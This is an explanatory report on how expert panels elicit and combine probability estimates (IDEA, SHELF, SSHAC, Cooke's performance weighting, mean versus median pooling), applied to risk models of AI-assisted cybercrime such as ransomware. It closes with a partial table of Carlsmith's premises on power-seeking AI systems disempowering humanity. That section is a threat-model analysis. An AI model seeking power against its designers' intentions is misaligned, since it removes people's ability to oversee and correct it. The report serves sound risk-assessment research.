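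The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, also starts with private judgements and a discussion. The group then has to agree on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so members can agree on a distribution even if their own opinions still differ. This makes the group weigh the arguments, which a formula cannot do, but the result depends heavily on whether the facilitator can stop the loudest person from deciding what the observer would believe.

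Each protocol would handle the five answers on entry 9 differently. Delphi organisers would circulate the investigator's reason and ask everyone again. IDEA, with equal weights, would give 0.79. A SHELF group would have to discuss how much weight an impartial observer would give her failed attacks, and it might settle on a distribution centred near 0.8 with a long tail extending below 0.65.

All three protocols are designed mainly to obtain values for quantities the organisers have already defined. If the panel decides that the model needs a fifth step, or that steps 3 and 4 are really a single step, the organisers have to stop and rebuild the model by some other procedure.

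### SSHAC: building and reviewing a whole model

The SSHAC process came about because two large studies in the 1980s, both using experts, reached significantly different results about the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, then sponsored a committee to recommend how such studies should use experts. The committee reported in 1997.

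A SSHAC team builds a model of where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how strongly they shake a site. The model is usually a logic tree, whose branches are alternative theories or values, each with a weight. The team aims to represent what the NRC calls the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. For entry 9, a team might put the centre at 0.8, most of the weight between 0.75 and 0.9, and the limits at 0.6 and 0.95.

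In the usual form of a SSHAC study, the evaluators agree on one distribution that shows how much room the evidence leaves for different answers, rather than on which answer is right. They keep an interpretation that only one person holds if it can be defended, and drop any that the team considers indefensible. The NRC warns against keeping an indefensible interpretation with a tiny weight to look inclusive. It also warns that a team that considers only published models may end up with too narrow a range, because those models may not cover everything that could be true.

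In its 1997 report, which the NRC was still following in 2012, the committee asked teams to represent the views that the larger informed technical community would have if it conducted the study itself. By 2018 the NRC was asking for defensible interpretations instead. The later wording suits AI better, because there is hardly an established community of AI risk modellers whose views a team could represent.

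SSHAC keeps several roles apart that an ordinary expert review tends to mix:

- A resource expert presents data, with its limits, and does not say what it implies for the hazard.
- A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it under questioning.
- An evaluator weighs the data and the competing models, builds the team's own model from them, and takes responsibility for the result.
- A peer reviewer checks whether the team considered all the relevant evidence and justified its choices.

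People may change roles if they do so openly. An evaluator who has published a model can act as its proponent for one session and then go back to judging it impartially. The NRC reports that some experts in this position have pointed out the weaknesses of their own models and even proposed that the team not use them.

A full study centers on three workshops. At the first, participants identify the issues that matter most to the result and the data available on them. At the second, proponents of rival models debate each other and answer the evaluators' questions. The evaluators then build a preliminary model, and at the third workshop they see what it implies and defend it to the peer reviewers. They do most of the model building in working meetings between the workshops.

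The peer reviewers follow the project from its plan to its final report, which is why the NRC calls them participatory. A reviewer who sees only the finished model may find an error that forces the team to repeat almost the entire study. The reviewers judge whether the evaluators have justified their model adequately, and they don't have to agree with it. At the end they write a letter saying whether the team followed the process and defended its technical judgements.

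The committee defined four levels of study, all with the same aim. Higher levels involve more people and more contact between them.

| Level | Evaluators | Peer reviewers | How outside experts contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two | About two | Little or no contact; the team relies mainly on the literature |
| 2 | A small team | Two or more | The team contacts resource experts and proponents individually |
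| 3 | Five or more in each team | Four to seven | Workshops; each team builds one shared model |
| 4 | Five to ten individuals, or four to six small teams, for each part of the model | Four to seven | Workshops; each expert or team builds a model, and a facilitator combines them |

The NRC considers that Levels 3 and 4 give a regulator equal assurance, and Level 3 has become the usual choice for nuclear plants. Even Level 1 requires more than one peer reviewer, and the reviewers must be involved before the study is finished. SaferAI's minimum for its baseline scenarios is a full review by one specialist, which would not meet the Level 1 requirement.

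It is hard to say whether all this produces better estimates. The NRC acknowledges that it has no quantitative test of whether a team has captured the centre, body and range, so it relies on the team's adherence to the process and on the reviewers' endorsement. It describes its comparison of the four levels as subjective and based on experience. In 2018 it also found that there was too little experience to write detailed guidelines for other natural hazards such as tsunamis. AI-assisted crime differs from earthquakes much more than tsunamis do, if only because criminals react to defences. The separation of roles looks easier to carry over to AI-assisted crime than the assurance that regulators draw from it.

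### Choosing the panel and keeping the checkers independent

Few people know both AI and the area of risk, as Murray and colleagues point out, so an organiser has to combine people who can each judge part of the register. Entry 3 needs someone who investigates criminal groups. Entry 9 needs someone who tests AI systems and someone who has seen how real attacks fail. The NRC similarly looks for evaluators with a strong technical background and the ability to judge other people's models fairly, and is prepared to teach an otherwise suitable expert how hazard analysis works. A police investigator who has never seen a benchmark could likewise join an AI panel if the organiser explained how benchmarks work.

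The NRC advises organisers to write down their selection criteria and share them with the candidates. The criteria include evidence of expertise such as reviewed publications, experience of the problem or a similar one, enough time, and willingness to defend a position and to simplify. The team should include people from different specialities and employers. Explicit criteria make it easier to remove someone who turns out to have no time for the work or cannot be impartial.

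Employees of AI companies present the hardest choice. They may be the only people who know what an unreleased system can do, but their employer may have a lot of money at stake in the answer. The NRC does not automatically exclude people with conflicts of interest, but it considers documenting those conflicts best practice. Under the SSHAC roles, a company's researcher could present test results as a resource expert, or argue as a proponent that the benchmark exercise is a good guide to step 1. People with no stake in the company would then decide what figure goes into the model.

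Independence matters most for whoever checks the finished work. An organisation that suggested 0.8 for step 1 cannot give an independent opinion on whether 0.8 is justified, so a body that helps build a risk model should not audit it. Continuous peer review makes this rule somewhat harder to follow, because reviewers who comment for months will influence the model. The NRC tells them to avoid being drawn into the technical assessments. Organisers could also log every reviewer suggestion that the team adopts and have someone else check those entries.

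The appointment process is a weaker point. In a SSHAC study, the sponsor, which pays for the work and owns the results, selects the project manager, who then selects the chair of the peer reviewers. An AI company that copied this arrangement would indirectly choose the people who certify its risk model. In nuclear studies, the regulator provides a further check because it can observe the workshops and decides for itself whether to accept the study. Where no regulator does this for AI, it would be safer for someone other than the company to appoint the chair.

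Independent experts are also hard to find in a small field. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, who helped write SaferAI's methodology, also co-wrote the survey of open problems by Jackson and colleagues. Nuclear studies have had similar overlaps. When the US Department of Energy updated its assessment of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain between 2005 and 2007, six of the eight experts had been on the original panel, according to the NRC. They knew the problem well but were revising their own earlier judgements.

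### Time and cost

According to the NRC, time, effort and cost increase most between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 3 or 4 study needs a project manager who spends at least half of their working time on it, and the NRC has found that paying outside experts helps to keep them involved until the documentation is finished. One Level 3 study of ground shaking that the NRC describes took a year and included three workshops. Another, which mapped the sources of earthquakes across the central and eastern United States, ran from September 2008 to December 2011 with a team of about 15 and eight peer reviewers.

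Sponsors would like to pay for the lowest level a regulator will accept. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009), a US Geological Survey report that drew on workshops with about 40 scientists and engineers, recommended that sponsors choose the level with the regulator. The NRC has endorsed this advice.

A three-year study would be little use for a model like SaferAI's, which covers the next 12 months and takes up to a month of part-time work from its experts. The NRC also allows a Level 2 study that includes parts of Level 3, which might suit AI better. The team could add one workshop at which proponents argue in front of the evaluators, or have a peer reviewer sit in on its meetings. For the invented model, the workshop could be limited to the possible second route past step 4 and the five parameters that might change the regulator's decision. The team could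 deal with the remaining entries by telephone.

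## How are numbers drawn from experts and combined?

After a session, the organisers have several answers for each parameter, but the risk model needs a single number or distribution for each. Both the form of the questions and the formula for combining the answers affect the result. In the invented example, two common formulas applied to the same three answers can give totals that differ by a factor of three.

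### IDEA's four questions

The IDEA protocol asks for a range before it asks for a best guess. For step 4 of the invented model, the organisers would ask each expert to imagine 100 attempts that have already passed the first three steps, and to say how many would also pass the fourth:

1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

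Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain the order and wording of the questions in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it, so they are asked for the extremes first, which makes them think about what could make the number very low or very high. The word "plausible" discourages uninformative limits such as 0 and 100. The lowest confidence experts can give is 50%, because a lower figure would mean they think the truth probably lies outside their own range, which they rarely believe.

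Since the experts choose their own confidence levels, the organisers have to rescale the ranges before they can compare them. If L, B and U are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, C is the expert's confidence, and S is the level the organisers want for everyone, then:

- new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C
- new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, and they are 70% confident that the true value is between 10% and 30%. To convert this to a 90% confidence range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/70. The lower limit becomes 20 − 10 × 90/70, or about 7%, and the upper limit becomes about 33%. If the formula gives an impossible value, such as a probability below zero, the organisers use the nearest possible value instead.

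Hemming and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts were less overconfident when they stated their own confidence level for a range and the analysts rescaled it, although asking everyone for a 90% range would be simpler.

The formula is crude because it rescales ranges linearly. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 70% range of 10–30% corresponds to a 90% range of about 4–36%, but the formula gives a narrower range, which makes the expert look more certain than they are. Hemming and colleagues use it mainly to let experts compare their ranges during the discussion, and they encourage anyone whose rescaled range looks wrong to change it in the second round.

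IDEA drops the fourth question for a single event that will either happen or not, because the expert's answer is already a degree of belief and asking how confident they are in it would be confusing. Murray and colleagues use all four questions for every parameter. For the parameters that are chances of success, this makes sense if experts think of them as success rates over many attempts.

An expert's four answers do not define a full probability distribution, so analysts who want to run a simulation have to choose one. Hemming and colleagues leave open whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a most likely value. Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the most likely value and fit a beta distribution, or a variant of it, to each expert's answers.

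Whether an expert's best guess is the most likely value, the median or the mean can matter a great deal for damage estimates. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the average damage per successful attack is between $0.4m and $10m, and this uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The most likely value is then about $0.8m, the median is $2m and the mean is about $3.2m. The expert could honestly offer any of the three as a best guess, but calculating expected damage requires the mean.

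### Cooke's classical model

Most users of IDEA give every expert the same weight. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed an alternative, the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on seed questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

For each question, an expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest value, an even chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it lies above the highest. The three values therefore create four bins, and over many questions a well-calibrated expert will find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in them. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions with these results:

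| Where the true value fell | Expected number out of 10 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 2 |

Half of the true values fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, when only one in ten should have. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out how to turn this mismatch into a score. With M seed questions, s for the share of true values in each bin and p for the share that should be there, the analyst calculates 2M times the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four bins. Here that is:

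20 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)] ≈ 10.6

The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. Under the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is about 0.014, or about once in 70 such tests.

The chi-square curve is accurate only with many questions, and Hanea and Nane show that it is a poor approximation with ten. Counting every way that ten true values can fall into the four bins gives an exact figure of about 0.0095 for this expert. Small differences between scores mean little in any case. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, for an expert whose bins hold 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values. Hanea and Nane describe a second expert who gave almost identical answers, except that four of the medians happened to equal the true values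 exactly. Those four true values counted as falling in the lower of the two middle bins, and the score dropped to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score. This score compares the probability the expert puts in each bin with the share of the whole scale that the bin covers, and it is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100%, quantiles of 30%, 50% and 70% score 0.55, while 40%, 50% and 60% score 1.14. The scale usually runs from just below the lowest value anyone gave to just above the highest, so it depends on the panel.

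An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. The table below uses two calibration scores from Hanea and Nane and includes the expert from the worked example as Expert 3. The information scores are invented.

| | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 59% |
| Expert 2 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 38% |
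| Expert 3 | 0.014 | 1.50 | 0.02 | 3% |

Expert 3 gave the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because calibration scores often vary by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores vary much less. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert's weight is zero. They usually try each possible minimum and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score. This can leave only one or two experts on a panel of ten with any weight, which some analysts find hard to explain to the others on the panel.

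### Do performance weights work?

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies done before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later applications were statistically accurate. Combining experts' judgements helps a great deal, however the analysts do it. In 74 studies Hanea and Nane examined, only about 7% of the combined distributions, including those with equal weights, scored below 0.05. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, also found that pooled judgements almost always outperformed individual ones.

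It is harder to show that performance weights are better than equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that clients commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 32 of them when the researchers used the same seed questions to set and test the weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had pointed out in 2008 that this test is lenient. He proposed leaving out one seed question at a time, setting the weights from the rest, and testing them on the missing question. Performance weights won in 9 of his 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by luck about a fifth of the time. Lin and Cheng extended this test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but found no significant advantage when they extended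 it to 40.

Cooke replied that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks 20%. If half the tosses are heads, the two deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. But when the analyst removes one tails result, the remaining data favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this combination on the removed toss. The reverse happens when a heads result is removed. Over ten tosses, the combination's likelihood falls to about a hundredth of what equal weights would give.

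Later tests held back more of the questions. Cooke split 13 large panels into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights in their 33 studies, and performance weights did better in 26. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result that lopsided would be about 0.001. With 40 of the earlier studies added and every split counted, performance weights did better in 54 of 73 studies.

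Performance weights win these comparisons because they produce narrower ranges. When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on new questions, performance-weighted combinations had about 75% of the calibration score of equal-weighted ones, but about twice the information score. A regulator worried about underestimating damage might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges that equal weights give. Cooke designed the performance-weighting method, and most of this evidence uses his scoring rule. On a different measure, the distance between the median and the true value, performance weights still did better in 74% of predictions in Eggstaff and colleagues' data. Hanea and Nane nevertheless accept that equal weights often do well when analysts want only a best estimate.

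The advantage also varies between studies. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights however many questions the researchers used to set them. Colson and Cooke found no link between the size of the advantage and the number of experts or seed questions. The advantage was larger where the best expert was well calibrated, so the method seems to depend on having at least one such expert. All of these tests rely on seed questions, because the quantities the clients wanted to know have rarely become known.

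### What could serve as seed questions for AI risk?

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field, has the same form as the questions the organisers care about, and requires experts to reason about uncertainty instead of remembering a fact. Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they concern the same subject as the organisers' questions or a neighbouring one, and by whether the answer already exists or lies in the future. The examples in this table are invented, but the ratings are from Hanea and Nane.

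| | Future answer | Existing but unpublished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable: in a trial that will report next month, how many of 100 participants will get past a realistic defence with AI help? | Reasonably desirable: what was the average loss in an insurer's claims for AI-assisted attacks last year? |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonably desirable: how many newly found software flaws will attackers exploit next month? | Last resort: how often did hired testers break into companies in the years before AI assistance? |

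The questions that are easier to find are mostly about current crime and defence, while a model's uplift depends on how AI will change them. An investigator who estimates last year's losses well may be no better than others at predicting what a new AI system will do. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of judgement carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

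Trials of AI assistance are the closest match. Murray and colleagues ask experts what a parameter would be if an AI system could solve a particular task, and a trial using such a system measures almost the same quantity. But trials are expensive, and their results soon go out of date as AI systems improve. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical one-day workshop, and organisers are unlikely to find 15 unpublished trials. Experts who work at AI companies might also have seen the results already. Organisers could also score the experts' past forecasts about AI.

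If a mixed panel answers seed questions that are half about criminal groups and half about AI systems, specialists in each field may do badly on the other half, and a single score will undervalue both. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels with their own seed questions where resources allow. An AI panel could then set weights for the benchmark entries, and a crime panel for the number of groups. Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises but weight everyone equally. Equal weighting is probably the sensible choice for AI until better seed questions exist.

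### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds

Even if every expert gets equal weight, there are different ways to combine their estimates. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of success at a step as 1%, 5% and 40%. The mean is 15.3% and the median is 5%. A third option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds here are 1/99, 5/95 and 40/60. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.071, which converts back to a probability of 6.6%.

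The table shows what happens to each result if one expert becomes more extreme.

| | 1%, 5%, 40% | 1%, 5%, 90% | 0.01%, 5%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3% | 32.0% | 15.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 14.4% | 1.5% |

The mean is right if one of the three experts is correct and the analysts have no idea which. Out of 1,000 attempts that reach the step, the experts expect 10, 50 and 400 to pass, for a mean of about 153. The mean is a natural choice for a risk model because expected damage rises in proportion to the chance of success, but one very high answer can dominate the result.

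Hemming and colleagues describe a real case in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef in the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, yet the mean was 10.16. After a discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true density of 0.14.

Analysts use the median when they suspect that an extreme answer comes from a misunderstanding or a slip, such as a percentage typed as a fraction. But the extreme answer may come from the only person who has seen the relevant evidence, like the investigator in the earlier session who had studied failed attacks. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking experts to explain outliers in the discussion, and removing an outlier only if it is clearly wrong.

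The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the experts' answers are combined. Suppose new evidence triples every expert's odds. The geometric mean gives 17.5% in either order, while the ordinary mean gives 27.7% if the experts update first and 35.2% if the analysts combine the answers first. Statisticians call a rule with this property "externally Bayesian". However, a single expert who answers 0% forces the geometric mean to 0%, whatever the others think. The third column of the table shows a milder form of this problem, which matters for AI risk because many of the probabilities are small and experts have little basis for telling 1% from 0.01%.

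None of these formulas accounts for experts who got their opinions from the same source. In the invented model, replacing the median with the mean for this one step would roughly triple expected damage. Analysts should therefore choose the formula before they see the answers, and also report the results from the others.

### Combining ranges

Analysts who combine ranges face a similar choice. In most uses of IDEA, they average the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. This is quick and requires no assumption about the shape of each expert's distribution, but it can give strange results when experts disagree. If one expert's 90% range is 5–15% and another's is 65–75%, averaging the limits gives 35–45%, a narrow range that both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging the two distributions instead gives a 90% range of roughly 6% to 74%, which reflects the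 disagreement.

Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of their 33 studies, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the ranges produced by averaging experts' limits as inaccurate, usually because they were too narrow. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge this evidence and say that the choice needs further investigation, but they still recommend averaging the limits for now because participants understand it easily. For a risk model that goes on to simulate the total anyway, that hardly seems a good enough reason to use ranges that are often too narrow.

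### Keeping each expert's answers together

The formulas so far deal with one parameter at a time, but a risk model has several, and an expert's answers may make sense only when taken together. Suppose a police investigator and an AI specialist estimate two quantities with AI assistance, and both accept the model's figures of eight attempts per group and $2m of damage per success.

| | Groups | Chance that all four steps succeed | Expected yearly damage |
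|---|---|---|---|
| Police investigator | 400 | 0.06 | $384m |
| AI specialist | 200 | 0.12 | $384m |

The investigator thinks AI will attract 200 new groups, most of whose attempts will fail. The specialist thinks the existing groups will get better. They agree on the total, $384m. But if a simulation draws the number of groups from one randomly chosen expert and the chance of success from another, it will sometimes combine 400 groups with a chance of 0.12 and get $768m, and sometimes combine 200 groups with a chance of 0.06 and get $192m. The average over all four combinations is $432m, which neither expert would accept.

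Murray and colleagues avoid the implausible combinations by picking one expert at random for each run of the simulation and sampling all the parameters from that person's answers. The final distribution is an equally weighted mixture of the distributions that each expert's answers imply. Analysts who had performance weights could use the same method and pick the better-scoring experts more often.

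The method misses links an expert sees between quantities when their separate answers don't include them. For example, the investigator may be unsure whether AI will attract 100 or 300 newcomers, but believe that a larger influx would include more beginners. The organisers have to ask about such links and build them into the model.

### Morgan's objection to averaging

Even a coherent average of experts' probabilities can hide a disagreement that matters. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run expert elicitations on climate change and air pollution, argued in 2014 that averaging can mislead when experts disagree about what causes what. In such cases, he recommended running the model separately for each view to see whether the disagreement affects the conclusion.

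The investigator and the AI specialist hold different pictures in this sense, although their totals are identical. Suppose the regulator, whose limit is $300m a year, is considering a safeguard that would stop newcomers, but not established groups, from using the AI system. In the investigator's view, the 200 established groups succeed in 9% of their attempts and the 200 newcomers in 3%, so the safeguard would reduce the damage to $288m, which is below the limit. In the specialist's view there are no newcomers, so the damage would stay at $384m. Averaging the two results gives $336m, which would lead the regulator to conclude wrongly that the safeguard helps somewhat but not enough. The safeguard either brings the damage below the limit or has no effect, depending on which expert is right, and the regulator could find out by counting first-time attackers.

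Separate runs would also show when a disagreement doesn't matter to a decision. Before the safeguard, the estimated damage was above $300m under both views, so the regulator could require some form of protection without deciding who was right. Hemming and colleagues, citing Morgan, recommend that organisers publish each expert's final estimates beside the group's figure so that readers can see how far the experts disagree.

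A regulator who needs one figure for the total still has to combine the views. The logic trees in SSHAC earthquake studies postpone this by keeping rival theories separate until the end of the calculation. An AI panel could do the same with two weighted branches, one for newcomers and one for more capable professionals. Anyone who disagreed with the weights could then change them and recalculate the total.

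## What have expert reviews of AI risk models done and found?

An average can hide a disagreement about causes, as Morgan warned. SaferAI found an example the first time it tried its method on a panel.

### One parameter, two groups

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop about one step of one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks a large company. Experts estimated the chance that the group would create and deploy working malicious software with an AI system's help, assuming it had already completed the earlier steps. The organisers gave them a baseline of 25% without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study.

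The measure of the AI system's ability was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles from competitions. Each puzzle has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed. The experts considered five puzzles, with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest the AI system could solve.

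The organisers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and nine took part. Two left after the first hour. The organisers later discarded the answers of two others, who had misunderstood the question. The published figures for the three hardest puzzles therefore come from five people.

The experts' main estimate was that AI systems of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. They estimated that a system that could solve nearly everything in the benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. Murray and colleagues published every answer from both rounds, so readers can calculate each group's average before and after its discussion.

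| First solve time of the hardest puzzle solved | Group A, first round | Group A, final | Group B, first round | Group B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

On the easiest puzzle, one member of group B answered 75% before the five-minute discussion and 30% after it, which suggests that the discussion cleared up a misreading. On the fourth puzzle, the members of group A moved from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two remaining members of group B went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the group averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. With so few people, this could be chance. But if SaferAI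 had run only one group, it would have reported close agreement on a figure that the other group disagreed with.

The split follows the arguments each group heard. It does not simply follow employers, because the organisers had put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Members of group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a system able to solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Members of group B argued that a puzzle is one isolated problem, whereas real attacks are messy and few people know how to get good work out of an AI system. One of them wrote after the discussion that they ought to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

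The two groups disagree about the assumption that the benchmark is a good guide to this step, which is the same kind of assumption as entry 9 in the invented register. The organisers had asked only for a number, and they learned about the disagreement because they also collected reasons. The disagreement also affects the total. In a model that multiplies its steps, group A's 72% would make expected damage 2.9 times the baseline, and group B's 38% would make it 1.5 times. The average of all five answers, 58%, gives 2.3 times, which neither group believed.

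The question had other weaknesses. Participants asked how well defended the target was, how long the attackers had, and whether "can solve" meant once or every time, and they answered with slightly different assumptions. Some also said they felt drawn to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles of this kind would not help. They recommended measuring the step more directly, for instance with trials comparing people with and without AI assistance.

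### Nine models and fifty estimates

Later in 2025, SaferAI applied the method to complete risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Experts took part at four points, and the number of experts varied widely between them.

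| Task | Experts |
|---|---|
| Developing and refining the list of scenarios | 4, over several rounds |
| Reviewing the baseline figures of each model | 1 per model |
| Estimating the effect of AI in one of the nine models | 9 |
| Checking the estimates of AI's effect that a language model produced | 1 |

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists to recruit the nine for the third task. The nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals lock a firm's data, steal it and demand payment. The model had ten parameters to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert was asked for 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of the four IDEA answers and a reason, or 200 numbers per expert in each round. The experts worked on their own time, and experienced forecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds.

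Murray and colleagues used a language model for the other eight risk models because suitable experts were scarce and the process was demanding. The language model simulated five specialists, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities than about chances of success. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied widely, and varied more as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. One reason may be that quantities have no upper limit, while a chance cannot exceed 100%.

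The notes of their discussion are more useful than the variance because they record what the disagreements were about:

- On the number of attackers, some experts thought that the main barrier was not technical. Established ransomware operations choose whom they work with, and some have asked for a deposit, so AI would not let many newcomers in. Others expected newcomers to manage without such a partner, especially in countries with weak law enforcement.
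- On attempts, they accepted that AI could save a lot of technical work, but were unsure whether criminals would want to attack more often and attract more attention.
- On whether a victim pays, many doubted that a benchmark of technical skill says anything about negotiating. Some pointed out that companies often decide by policy, whatever the attacker says.

In the invented model, the first of these is entry 3, which assumes that the number of groups stays at 200. Real specialists gave reasons for and against this assumption, and a modeller could look for evidence on each reason, such as data on how many first-time attackers work alone.

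Some individual answers were also odd. One expert gave a value only a third of the baseline they had been shown, which looks like a slip. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI ability. Murray and colleagues mention this as a break in the pattern, but it may not be a mistake, because someone who thinks a benchmark has no bearing on a parameter should give the same answer at every level.

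The width of an expert's range was not a reliable guide to how far their estimate was from the group's average. If experts far from the average knew that they might be wrong, they would give wider ranges, and width would be strongly correlated with distance from the average. The correlation, calculated separately for each expert, ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. This compares the experts only with each other, and the whole panel could still have been far from the truth.

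In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. A system able to solve all the benchmark tasks raised it further, and no single parameter explained the increase across scenarios. But human experts had estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, and the increases they expected there were much larger than the language model's, sometimes more than ten times as large.

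The human panel's distribution for total damage was also heavily skewed. The panel's answers implied at least a 75% chance that the damage would be lower than the mean, or "expected", figure, and a small chance that it would be far higher.

In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms, current AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's reasoning that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to an artefact in its estimates. Where the baseline range had a long upper tail, the language model often gave a narrower, more symmetrical range for the assisted attack, which lowered the mean even if nothing else changed. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions.

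SaferAI's assumption that a system which solves a hard task also solves every easier one can be tested without a panel. For one of the two benchmarks, SaferAI ranked 47 tasks by difficulty. The best system on record had solved five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. SaferAI added up these ranks, got 113, and treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, whose ranks add up to 105. The system had solved only two of those 14 tasks, plus three much harder ones. The estimates labelled "current AI" therefore describe a system with rather different abilities from the real one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

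The reviews of the baselines come closest to checking someone else's assumptions. A specialist read each model in full, and when the specialist suggested a different value, SaferAI typically adopted it. Murray and colleagues worry that showing reviewers a finished model pulled their judgement towards its figures. No second reviewer checked the values that the first had supplied.

### Carlsmith's six premises

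Some years earlier, reviewers had put probabilities on the assumptions of a very different kind of model, in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would permanently disempower humanity. He did this by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

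| Premise, shortened | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically with advanced skills | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
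| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
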